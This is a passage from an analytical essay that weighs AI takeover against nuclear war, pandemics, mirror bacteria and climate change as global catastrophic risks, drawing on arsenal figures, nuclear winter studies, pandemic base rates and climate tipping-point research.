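The main objection to ranking failure to use AI first is that the most useful tools are often narrow ones that hardly anybody proposes to pause. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and can't do much else, and a flood model doesn't need access to anyone's bank account. Fortune made this point against Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. It did name one sceptic, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who sees no positive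 use for generative AI. But most proposals to slow AI concern the largest general-purpose models, so a government could stop companies from training bigger ones and still fund every scan reader and storm warning described here.

Defenders reply that, in practice, it is hard to restrict advanced AI without also restricting narrow tools. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Scientists use the same chips and many of the same algorithms for drug discovery, so a ban that strict could slow narrow tools too. A pause only on training runs above a certain size would mostly avoid this.

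A stronger reply, from Amodei, is that narrow tools can't deliver the benefits he has in mind. He expects AI to speed up biology by doing nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments. If he is right, a pause in general AI would lead to deaths that no collection of protein models could prevent. But to be a great biologist, such a system would have to plan over long periods and act without supervision, and these are the abilities that the takeover argument is about. A system that can run a virology laboratory would also interest people who want a weapon. Anyone who relies on Amodei's reply has to accept both risks.

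Success with narrow tools would also reduce the harm done by waiting for general ones. Bostrom imagines a medical advance, made without superintelligence, that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

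## The case for putting nuclear war or pandemics first

Waiting decades for safer AI would leave civilisation exposed to other dangers in the meantime. People who rank nuclear war or pandemics first argue that these dangers already exist. Nuclear missiles are deployed with crews on duty, and new diseases have killed people on a huge scale throughout recorded history. An AI takeover would require systems more capable than any that developers have shown so far.

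States have had nuclear weapons for 81 years and have used them in only one war. Anyone who argues for putting nuclear war first therefore has to explain how a nuclear war might start and why it would kill so many people.

### How a nuclear war could start

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were available for use. The states had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

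The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year. China now has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country, though it stores most of them separately from its missiles.

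Nuclear war could begin through escalation. A country that is losing an ordinary war might use a small nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping, and the enemy might answer with a larger one. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, and India struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. A Pakistani commander could have concluded that India was trying to destroy his country's nuclear weapons, and that Pakistan had to use them or lose them. SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, so the episode shows restraint as well as danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) adds the war in Ukraine, during which Russia has made lightly veiled nuclear threats, and Iran, where nobody outside the country is sure what became of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium after the American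 and Israeli attacks of 2025.

A false alarm could also start a war. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president who wants to fire before his own missiles are destroyed has only minutes to decide. In 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to use far more than five.

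Leaders could also misread a real event. Russia has fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but it can also carry nuclear ones, and nobody on the ground can tell which kind it is carrying until it lands. Matt Korda, who works on SIPRI's estimates, warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian states may not get accurate information in a crisis.

### Arms control after New START

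New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes it as the last of a series of agreements that began in 1972. Inspections had ended in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.

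Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down and wanted any new treaty to include China, which refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said after the treaty expired that they would still observe its central limits as long as the United States did. Outsiders will find compliance harder to check without the official figures that the two countries declared under the treaty.

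On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons. However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the three countries have had a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

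Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that treaties designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three. Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before launching certain missiles. Russia already exchanges such warnings with each of the other two.

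The end of New START probably doesn't make a war between the United States and Russia much more likely before 2030. Each country could have destroyed the other's cities while obeying the treaty, and they still use many of the Cold War arrangements for avoiding accidents. The treaty's end matters more over ten years. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads, and a government that can't verify what its rival has is likely to plan for the worst.

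### Nuclear winter

The explosions, and the fires they started, would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. The much larger estimates depend on nuclear winter, a chain of events that could spread the harm to countries no bomb had hit:

1. Explosions over cities start fires across a wide area. These may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards.
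2. The smoke carries black soot. Rain soon washes out whatever stays low, but soot that rises above the weather can take years to come down, as the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains.
3. Sunlight warms the soot, which lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop.
5. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail. Governments keep what food they have, and people in countries that import food starve.

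In a 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues quantified the last steps. They used a climate model to work out the weather that would follow each of six amounts of soot, then estimated how much food farms and fisheries could still produce. They assumed that international food trade would stop.

| War | Weapons (explosive power of each) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Starved by the end of the second year |
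|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 (15 kilotons) | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 (15 kilotons) | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 (50 kilotons) | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 (100 kilotons) | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 (100 kilotons) | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
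| United States and Russia | 4,400 (100 kilotons) | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all but the smallest of these wars, deaths exceed the 820 million threshold for a global catastrophe. But some are larger than the countries could fight today. India and Pakistan have roughly 350 warheads between them, and most are probably much weaker than 100 kilotons. The war between the United States and Russia uses 4,400 warheads, more than all nine nuclear states have deployed. The two countries have enough in storage to make up the difference, but in a real war some warheads would be destroyed before launch, and others would hit missile silos in open country, where there is little to burn. So 5.3 billion deaths from famine is close to a worst case.

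#### The dispute over soot

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of what might end humanity, notes that scientists disagree about the climate effects and contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Reisner's team simulated a war like the smallest one in the table. They found that the fires would produce less soot and that very little of it would reach the upper atmosphere, so the climate would barely change.

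Much of the disagreement is about how much combustible material a city contains. Reisner's critics replied that the district he had simulated, modelled on part of Atlanta, held far less than a crowded South Asian city. In 2020 Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on the amount of fuel.

Evidence from past fires is inconclusive. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki didn't. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, some scientists predicted cooling far beyond the region, but the smoke stayed too low to cause it. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun warmed it, and stayed there for months. That supports the third step of the chain, though forest fires produce much less soot than a large nuclear war might.

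The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by the US government's main scientific advisers, found major uncertainties at every stage and recommended that research groups compare their models on the same scenarios. It didn't assess radioactive fallout. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which looks at what people could eat after such a war, uses the figure of 150 million tonnes of soot as one possibility among many.

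This dispute affects whether nuclear war belongs at the top of the ranking. Without the soot, even the largest war in the table would directly kill 360 million people, fewer than half the 820 million needed for a global catastrophe. Famine could still push the total past that threshold if the war cut off fuel, fertiliser and trade, but that would depend on how well the survivors organised themselves, and few researchers have studied it.

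### From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

A small yearly chance adds up. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding the event for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of it happening at least once is 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because adding the yearly chances would count futures with two events twice.

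The figure of 1% is a real estimate for nuclear war. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on whether people could survive on concentrate made from maple leaves, cites two models that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Such models have to guess at some of their most important inputs, such as how often a false alarm would persuade a president to fire, so other figures deserve a hearing too:

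| Yearly chance | By the end of 2029 | Over ten years | Chance of 77 years without a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 93% |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 79% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 46% |
| 3% | 9.4% | 26% | 10% |

The last column is a rough test of the estimates. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war between them. That record counts against a yearly chance of 3%, because the world would then have been lucky to avoid a war. It hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, though believers in deterrence see it as proof that the threat of retaliation works. The chance has also surely varied, and was higher during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 than in most years since.

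The expected death toll from nuclear war depends on both the chance of war and the effects of soot, so the uncertainties multiply. With a 1% yearly chance of war and 5.7 billion deaths if it happens, the expected loss by the end of 2029 is about 180 million lives. With a 0.1% yearly chance and 360 million deaths, the expected loss is a little over one million. Someone can therefore rank nuclear war far above every other danger or well below tuberculosis without making an obvious mistake.

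### Pandemics

The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of everyone alive. The same share today would be about 230 million.

Teams in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament estimated how often a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that they usually put the historical rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and most often at 0.3 to 0.35%. A rate of 0.3% a year means a 3% chance over ten years and a 1% chance by the end of 2029. The chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu is somewhat lower, since that flu killed well over 1% of humanity.

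These rates depend heavily on the period chosen. Since 1900 only the 1918 influenza clearly qualifies, and one case in 126 years gives about 0.8% a year. A longer period includes more outbreaks, but most of it lacks reliable death counts.

The past may also be a poor guide to future risk. Air travel spreads disease faster, people are moving into new habitats, and an older population is more vulnerable. But doctors now have antibiotics and vaccines. Some of the worst epidemics in history, such as smallpox in the Americas, also struck people who had no immunity, and few populations are now so isolated. Most of the forecasters settled on estimates below the historical rate.

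COVID-19 shows what a milder pandemic can do. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) in 2020 and 2021. Countries had officially reported only 5.4 million deaths from the disease. Estimates through the end of 2023 are closer to 27 million, about a third of 1% of humanity.

A pandemic that killed as large a share of humanity as the 1918 flu would still fall far short of a global catastrophe, which would have to kill more than three times that share. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening by the end of 2029, the expected death toll is about 2.3 million, fewer than tuberculosis will probably kill in the same period. Putting pandemics first therefore requires believing that somebody might make a disease much worse than natural ones.

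No pandemic has been confirmed to come from an engineered disease, so the rate of such pandemics can't be estimated from history. Every group in the 2022 tournament thought a biological catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one. The main reason to expect worse in future is that the technology for engineering diseases is becoming cheaper and easier to use, partly because of AI.

#### Preparedness in 2026

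The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) argues that the United States is less ready for a pandemic than it was in 2024. It lists cuts to public health research, to stocks of medicines that companies have no commercial reason to make, and to the monitoring needed to detect an outbreak early. In 2025 the government cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine work, and in January 2026 the country left the WHO.

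WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though without the United States, and drug companies still know how to make a new vaccine within months. But monitoring matters most in the first weeks of an outbreak, before there is a vaccine, and fewer people now trust the officials who would ask them to take one. These failures make a new disease more likely to spread before anyone stops it, though not more likely to appear.

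#### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, but a few scientists had proposed doing so, mostly out of curiosity.

In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then multiply inside people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, killing on a scale that might threaten all life. The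 scientists urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe.

The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients in many habitats. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. Nobody can safely test this conclusion with a living mirror cell.

Mirror organisms are an exception to the argument that the means already exist. The scientists thought that making one was probably at least a decade away and would be expensive, so the possibility adds almost nothing to the risk before 2030, and probably little before 2036. But it may be one of the easiest risks to reduce, because very few laboratories could attempt it and hardly anyone has a reason to. Regulators would still have to write rules that stop mirror cells without stopping useful work on single mirror molecules,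 some of which might make good drugs.

### The Doomsday Clock

Articles about these dangers often cite the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it has published the clock since 1947. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

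A panel of experts sets the Doomsday Clock by discussion, without a formula, so nobody can convert 85 seconds into a probability. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, describes the clock as "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. The clock also reacts slowly. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, when nuclear war was probably closer than at any other time.

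The Doomsday Clock doesn't support ranking nuclear war first either, because the panel that sets it also considers climate change, biological threats and AI, and publishes a single time for all of them. The panel's members know a great deal about nuclear weapons, and their reasons for moving the hands are more informative than the number of seconds.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

The main objection to this ranking is that either disaster would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas an AI takeover might be permanent. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. If the worst war in the table killed 5.7 billion people, about 2.5 billion would be left, as many as were alive in 1950. They would have books and scrap metal, and some would remember how things worked. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at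 least a third of its people.

Some countries would be much better placed than others. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that New Zealand, which is far from any likely target, could feed its whole population through a severe nuclear winter without foreign trade on crops such as wheat and carrots, but only if farmers grew much more of them than they do now. Research on foods that need little sunlight is at an early stage, and testing for toxins was still under way when the maple leaf paper was written.

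Defenders of the ranking answer that 2.5 billion survivors would be worse off than the same number of people were in 1950. They would have lost much of their industry and trade, and the cold would last for years. They might fight over food with their remaining weapons, and hunger would make them more likely to die of disease. They would also find less coal and oil near the surface than earlier generations did. None of this shows that recovery would fail, but there is little basis for confidence that it would succeed, because nobody has seen an industrial civilisation collapse everywhere at once.

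Their better answer is that the objection matters much less if we count only people alive today. Extinction would then be about 1.4 times as bad as a war that killed 5.7 billion, so the war's expected loss would be larger if it were more than about 1.4 times as likely as extinction by AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 20 billion lives, the war would have to be more than about 3.5 times as likely.

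If 10 quadrillion future people count, the harm of a nuclear war depends almost entirely on the chance that humanity recovers. If one such war in a hundred led to a permanent collapse, extinction would be about 100 times as bad as the war. Someone who counted future people this way and still ranked nuclear war first would have to think it about 100 times as likely as extinction by AI, or think recovery much less certain.

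## The case for putting climate and ecological breakdown first

The planet is already warming, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may never happen. People who rank climate change first argue that a harm we are certain of should come before speculative ones, especially when it already kills people, grows as emissions continue and is partly irreversible. They usually count the loss of forests, reefs and insects as part of the same danger, because warming speeds up that loss and the loss makes food harder to grow.

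Only the warming is certain, though. People still disagree about whether it could kill a tenth of humanity or end civilisation.

### Warming so far and warming to come

Climate scientists measure warming against the average temperature from 1850 to 1900. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) puts the long-term rise at roughly 1.4°C. Single years vary around that figure. News.at's *COP31* (2026), citing the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, reports 1.55°C for 2024, the hottest year so far, and 1.43°C for 2025.

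The first nine months of 2026 averaged about 1.47°C. The year's figure will probably rise because of an El Niño that may be the strongest on record by December, according to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026). El Niño is a natural release of heat stored in the Pacific Ocean. It adds no heat to the planet, so some of the extra warmth will pass. WMO forecasts between 1.3°C and 1.9°C for each year from 2026 to 2030, with an 86% chance that at least one of them will be warmer than 2024.

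Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its projections:

| What governments do | Warming |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and still rising |
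| Carry out their climate pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |
| Follow the fastest cuts UNEP assessed | A peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, then a decline |

The fastest cuts would bring emissions in 2030 to 18% below their 2025 level. Current pledges would reduce them by 5 to 8%, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Even on the fastest path, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 is only about as likely as not. Doing so would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, eight years' worth of emissions, and UNEP doubts that removal on that scale is possible.

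Returning to 1.5°C wouldn't restore everything, as Debra Roberts, who co-wrote an earlier UNEP report on the subject, says in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Extinct species stay extinct, and ice that took thousands of years to build up won't re-form in a few decades. The WMO expects the changes of recent decades to do harm for hundreds of years and possibly thousands (*Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance*, 2026).

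### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. If you lean back a little in a chair, it drops forward again when you relax, but past a certain angle it falls over without any further push. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such thresholds in the journal *Science*. Their estimates for the two best-known cases, the Atlantic currents and the polar ice sheets, show how far apart the dangers are in time:

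| What would tip | Threshold (range) | Time to complete the change (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8°C) | 50 years (15 to 300) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3°C) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |

#### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north from the tropics. Near the Arctic the water cools, grows denser and sinks, then flows back south along the bottom. Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* explains that warming and fresh water from melting ice keep the surface water lighter. Less of it then sinks, and the currents weaken. Because the currents bring salt north, weaker currents leave the northern water even fresher, which weakens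 them further.

Researchers at Utrecht University doubt that the AMOC has one fixed temperature threshold. In their model it survived 5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at around 2°C when the rise was 2.5 parts per million a year, roughly today's rate. Slower warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* reports that the team puts the critical rate of warming at about 0.3°C per decade, which the world is approaching. But *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) reports that the critical rate depends on the state of the climate at the time, so 0.3°C per decade isn't a universal threshold.

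In the Utrecht team's more realistic simulations, the AMOC reached its tipping point around 2060 under both intermediate and high emissions, then took decades to weaken fully. So even a pessimistic model puts the collapse long after this decade. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the circulation weakened but didn't stop completely in any of 34 models under extreme warming, because winds around Antarctica kept driving it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has "medium confidence" that the circulation won't collapse abruptly before 2100, as Neves (2026) notes in *Corrente do Atlântico pode colapsar com aquecimento de 2°C, alerta estudo*.

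A collapse of the Atlantic currents would make northern Europe colder and drier and shift the tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend. A 2021 report by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that a collapse on top of 2.5°C of warming would roughly halve the land suited to growing wheat and maize. Farmers could plant other crops or move, but they would have only a few decades to do it. A Danish study found that weakened currents could recover if the climate cooled (Olenska and Rasmussen, 2026, *Atlantic Ocean currents can recover from severe climate weakening, study finds*). The oceanographer Femke de Jong thinks the effects could last for hundreds of years even if carbon dioxide returned to its pre-industrial level (Bicer, 2026, *Gulf Stream collapse could depend on rate of warming, scientists warn*). Both could be right, since the currents might recover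 but take centuries to do so, which would be too late to help farmers who had lost their land.

#### The ice sheets

Greenland's ice is up to three kilometres thick, so its surface is high enough to stay cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. When warm seawater melts the edge of the ice, the edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows into the sea more quickly.

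Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, and the vulnerable parts of West Antarctica could add about three. Armstrong McKay's central estimate is that Greenland would take 10,000 years to lose all its ice, which would raise the sea by an average of only seven centimetres a century. If it took 1,000 years, the average would be 70 centimetres a century. Roughly 230 million people live less than a metre above the high-tide line.

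The slowness of the melting also gives people a chance to reverse the warming. In 2023 Nils Bochow and colleagues found that Greenland's ice could survive a temporary overshoot of its threshold if temperatures came back down within a few centuries. Passing 1.5°C in the next few years therefore doesn't make the loss of the ice sheets inevitable, though staying that warm might.

### Three claims about collapse

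People who warn about climate change often don't distinguish between the claims that it will kill a great many people, that it will bring down some states, and that it will end civilisation. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

#### Loss of life

In 2026, heatwaves, drought and wildfires caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe, by preliminary estimates, and a glacier collapse and floods killed over 1,300 people in Nepal, according to Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026). The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021.

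Many heat deaths would have occurred in a stable climate too. A 2021 study attributed 37% of heat deaths in 43 countries to human-caused warming. If that share holds worldwide, warming kills about 200,000 people a year through heat. Floods, hunger and disease add to that number, while milder winters reduce it, and cold still kills more people than heat.

Infobae's *El Niño de tamaño descomunal impacta en un planeta ya sobrecalentado* (2026) reports that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, compared the climate crisis to a pandemic at this year's climate summit. That is an exaggeration for now, since COVID-19 killed nearly seven million people a year from 2020 to 2023, but it could come close to the truth later this century. In 2021 Daniel Bressler, an economist at Columbia University, estimated that if warming reached 4.1°C by 2100, temperature alone would have caused 83 million extra deaths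 by then, and would be causing 4.6 million a year. With warming of 2.4°C, the total would be about nine million.

Even 4.6 million deaths a year come to only 23 million in five years, less than 3% of the 820 million that would count as a global catastrophe. Climate change would have to cause a famine or a war to kill that many people so quickly.

#### Failing states and failing harvests

Daniel Steel and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a society has collapsed when it can no longer keep order or provide necessities such as food and water. They distinguished between local collapses, a "broken world" in which a few large states survive among many failed ones, and global collapse.

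Local collapse is the most believable of these, and for some low-lying islands UNEP warns that "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Those islands have small populations, and the evidence for larger countries is more disputed. A severe drought came before Syria's civil war, and Colin Kelley and colleagues calculated in 2015 that climate change had made such a drought two to three times as likely. Jan Selby and other critics answered that far fewer people had fled the drought than Kelley's team supposed, and that the government's farming policies had caused much of the damage.

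In a 2019 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, a panel of experts on climate and conflict judged that poverty, weak government and recent violence had contributed much more to civil wars than climate had. They gave a 13% chance that warming of 2°C would substantially increase the risk of armed conflict, and a 26% chance for 4°C.

Food is the most likely link between a hotter climate and a failed state. In 2025 Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each further degree of warming would cut world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people need, after allowing for how farmers adapt. Warming from 1.4°C to 2.8°C would therefore cut production by about 6% of what people need. The world could cope with that average loss over 70 years, since it already wastes far more food and feeds much of its grain to animals.

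Bad harvests in single years are a greater worry than the change in average yields. Four countries supply most of the world's maize exports, and at present there is almost no chance that all four will lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) put the yearly chance at 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C, if farmers go on growing the same maize in the same places. Farmers will probably adapt, so 86% is too high as a forecast. But governments tend to ban food exports when harvests fail, and a poor importing country might then be unable to buy grain at any price.

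Ecosystem loss also harms harvests. Insects pollinate most kinds of fruit, vegetables and nuts, and Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a shortage of pollinators already causes about 427,000 deaths a year because people eat less of these foods. Wheat, rice and maize pollinate themselves or rely on wind, so losing all bees would worsen diets but not cause mass starvation. Soil loss and dying reefs matter more to people who get most of their food from that soil or those reefs, and these people often have the weakest governments.

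#### The end of civilisation

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, led the best-known paper on this claim. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), he and ten colleagues argued that researchers had paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it was. They feared that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could reinforce one another. They also estimated that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. These places would include parts of two nuclear powers. The paper proposes questions for research but does not estimate the probability of collapse.

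Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate researchers already overuse scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Their criticism applies to the figure of two billion people, which assumes both high emissions and rapid population growth. UNEP has also lowered its projection of warming by 2100, which was 3 to 3.5°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Kemp's team answered that emissions are only part of the uncertainty, because the climate may respond to them more strongly than expected. With 2.8°C projected under current policies, a rise of 3°C is plausible, but 5°C would require much worse luck or policy.

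Kemp's team mentions, among other extreme possibilities, that low clouds over the oceans could break up and add about 8°C of warming. The study behind this put the threshold at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was 426.8 in 2025, according to The New Indian Express's *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026), so reaching the threshold would take about 300 years at the present rate of increase.

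The argument that civilisation would collapse therefore depends on how societies respond to the pressure, which climate models can't predict. "Climate Endgame" makes a good case for studying that question, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely.

### When the harm becomes fixed and when it falls

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne released this year will still be warming the planet generations from now. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. At that rate, the three and a quarter years to the end of 2029 would add about 0.065°C.

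Very little of the harm from those emissions comes before 2030, so climate change ranks low when risks are judged by deaths this decade. If warming kills 200,000 people a year through heat, it will kill about 650,000 by the end of 2029. Tuberculosis will kill several times as many in that time. Hardly any policy adopted today could reduce the number of heat deaths by then, because past emissions have already caused the warming.

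Climate change looks worse if we count the deaths that this decade's emissions will cause by 2100. Bressler's two scenarios differ by 74 million deaths and 1.7°C, or about 44 million deaths per degree. At that rate, a rough estimate is that 0.065°C of warming would cause nearly three million deaths, more than four times the number within the decade. A one in 3,000 chance of human extinction has about the same expected death toll, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover is less likely than that could put climate first.

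Three million is probably too low for the decade's choices as a whole. It leaves out famine, war and everything after 2100, and it counts only what people burn before 2030. A coal power station that opens in 2028 may run until the 2060s. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues calculated that existing power stations, factories and vehicles would release 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if their owners used them as normal, enough to add about 0.3°C. Owners can close power stations early, however, so some of these emissions could still be prevented, unlike those already in the air.

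The harm from this decade's choices about AI may also come later. But scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, while nobody can say how much a year of AI development adds to the chance of a takeover.

### The objection from extinction and money

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues that climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at about one in 1,000 over the next century, compared with one in ten for misaligned AI. Both figures are personal judgements, but there is a strong physical argument for a low climate estimate. People can't survive for long in heat so humid that sweat no longer cools them. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that such conditions would begin to appear after about 7°C of warming. They would cover most of the places where people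 now live only after 11 or 12°C, and even then cooler regions would remain.

The second half of the objection is that extra money would do more good elsewhere. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. Most of that was investment in profitable projects such as solar farms, so charitable giving is a fairer comparison. According to the ClimateWorks Foundation, foundations gave nearly $5 billion to climate work in 2023, while they give only tens of millions a year to preventing nuclear war.

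This is a good reason for a donor to look at the smaller causes first, but it is weak evidence that climate is the smaller danger, since a problem can attract a lot of money and still be far from solved. Emissions in 2025 were about as high as in 2024, the record year.

Defenders of the climate ranking reply that warming makes every other catastrophe more dangerous. A government short of water, grain and money will respond less well to an epidemic, and may quarrel with its neighbours. India and Pakistan, for example, share rivers that depend partly on Himalayan glaciers. If such tensions raised the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war from 1% to 1.05%, and that war killed 5.7 billion people, the increase would add 2.85 million expected deaths a year, about 14 times the current number of heat deaths caused by warming. But if the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.105%, and the war killed 360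 million, the increase would add only 18,000 expected deaths a year.

Nobody has measured how much warming raises the risk of nuclear war, so a reply that relies on this link can support almost any ranking of the risks. Deaths from a nuclear war that warming helped cause are also already included in nuclear war's expected toll.

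## The case that fear of AI is a distraction

Some people whose main concern is climate change say it gets too little attention because of alarm about AI. Other critics of this alarm are more concerned about the harm AI already does to people, or distrust the companies that make AI.

Critics who call alarm about future AI a distraction can mean three things. The alarm may draw attention away from the harm AI does now, or from dangers outside AI, above all climate change. Or it may serve AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are and helping them shape regulation. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

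### Harm that AI does now

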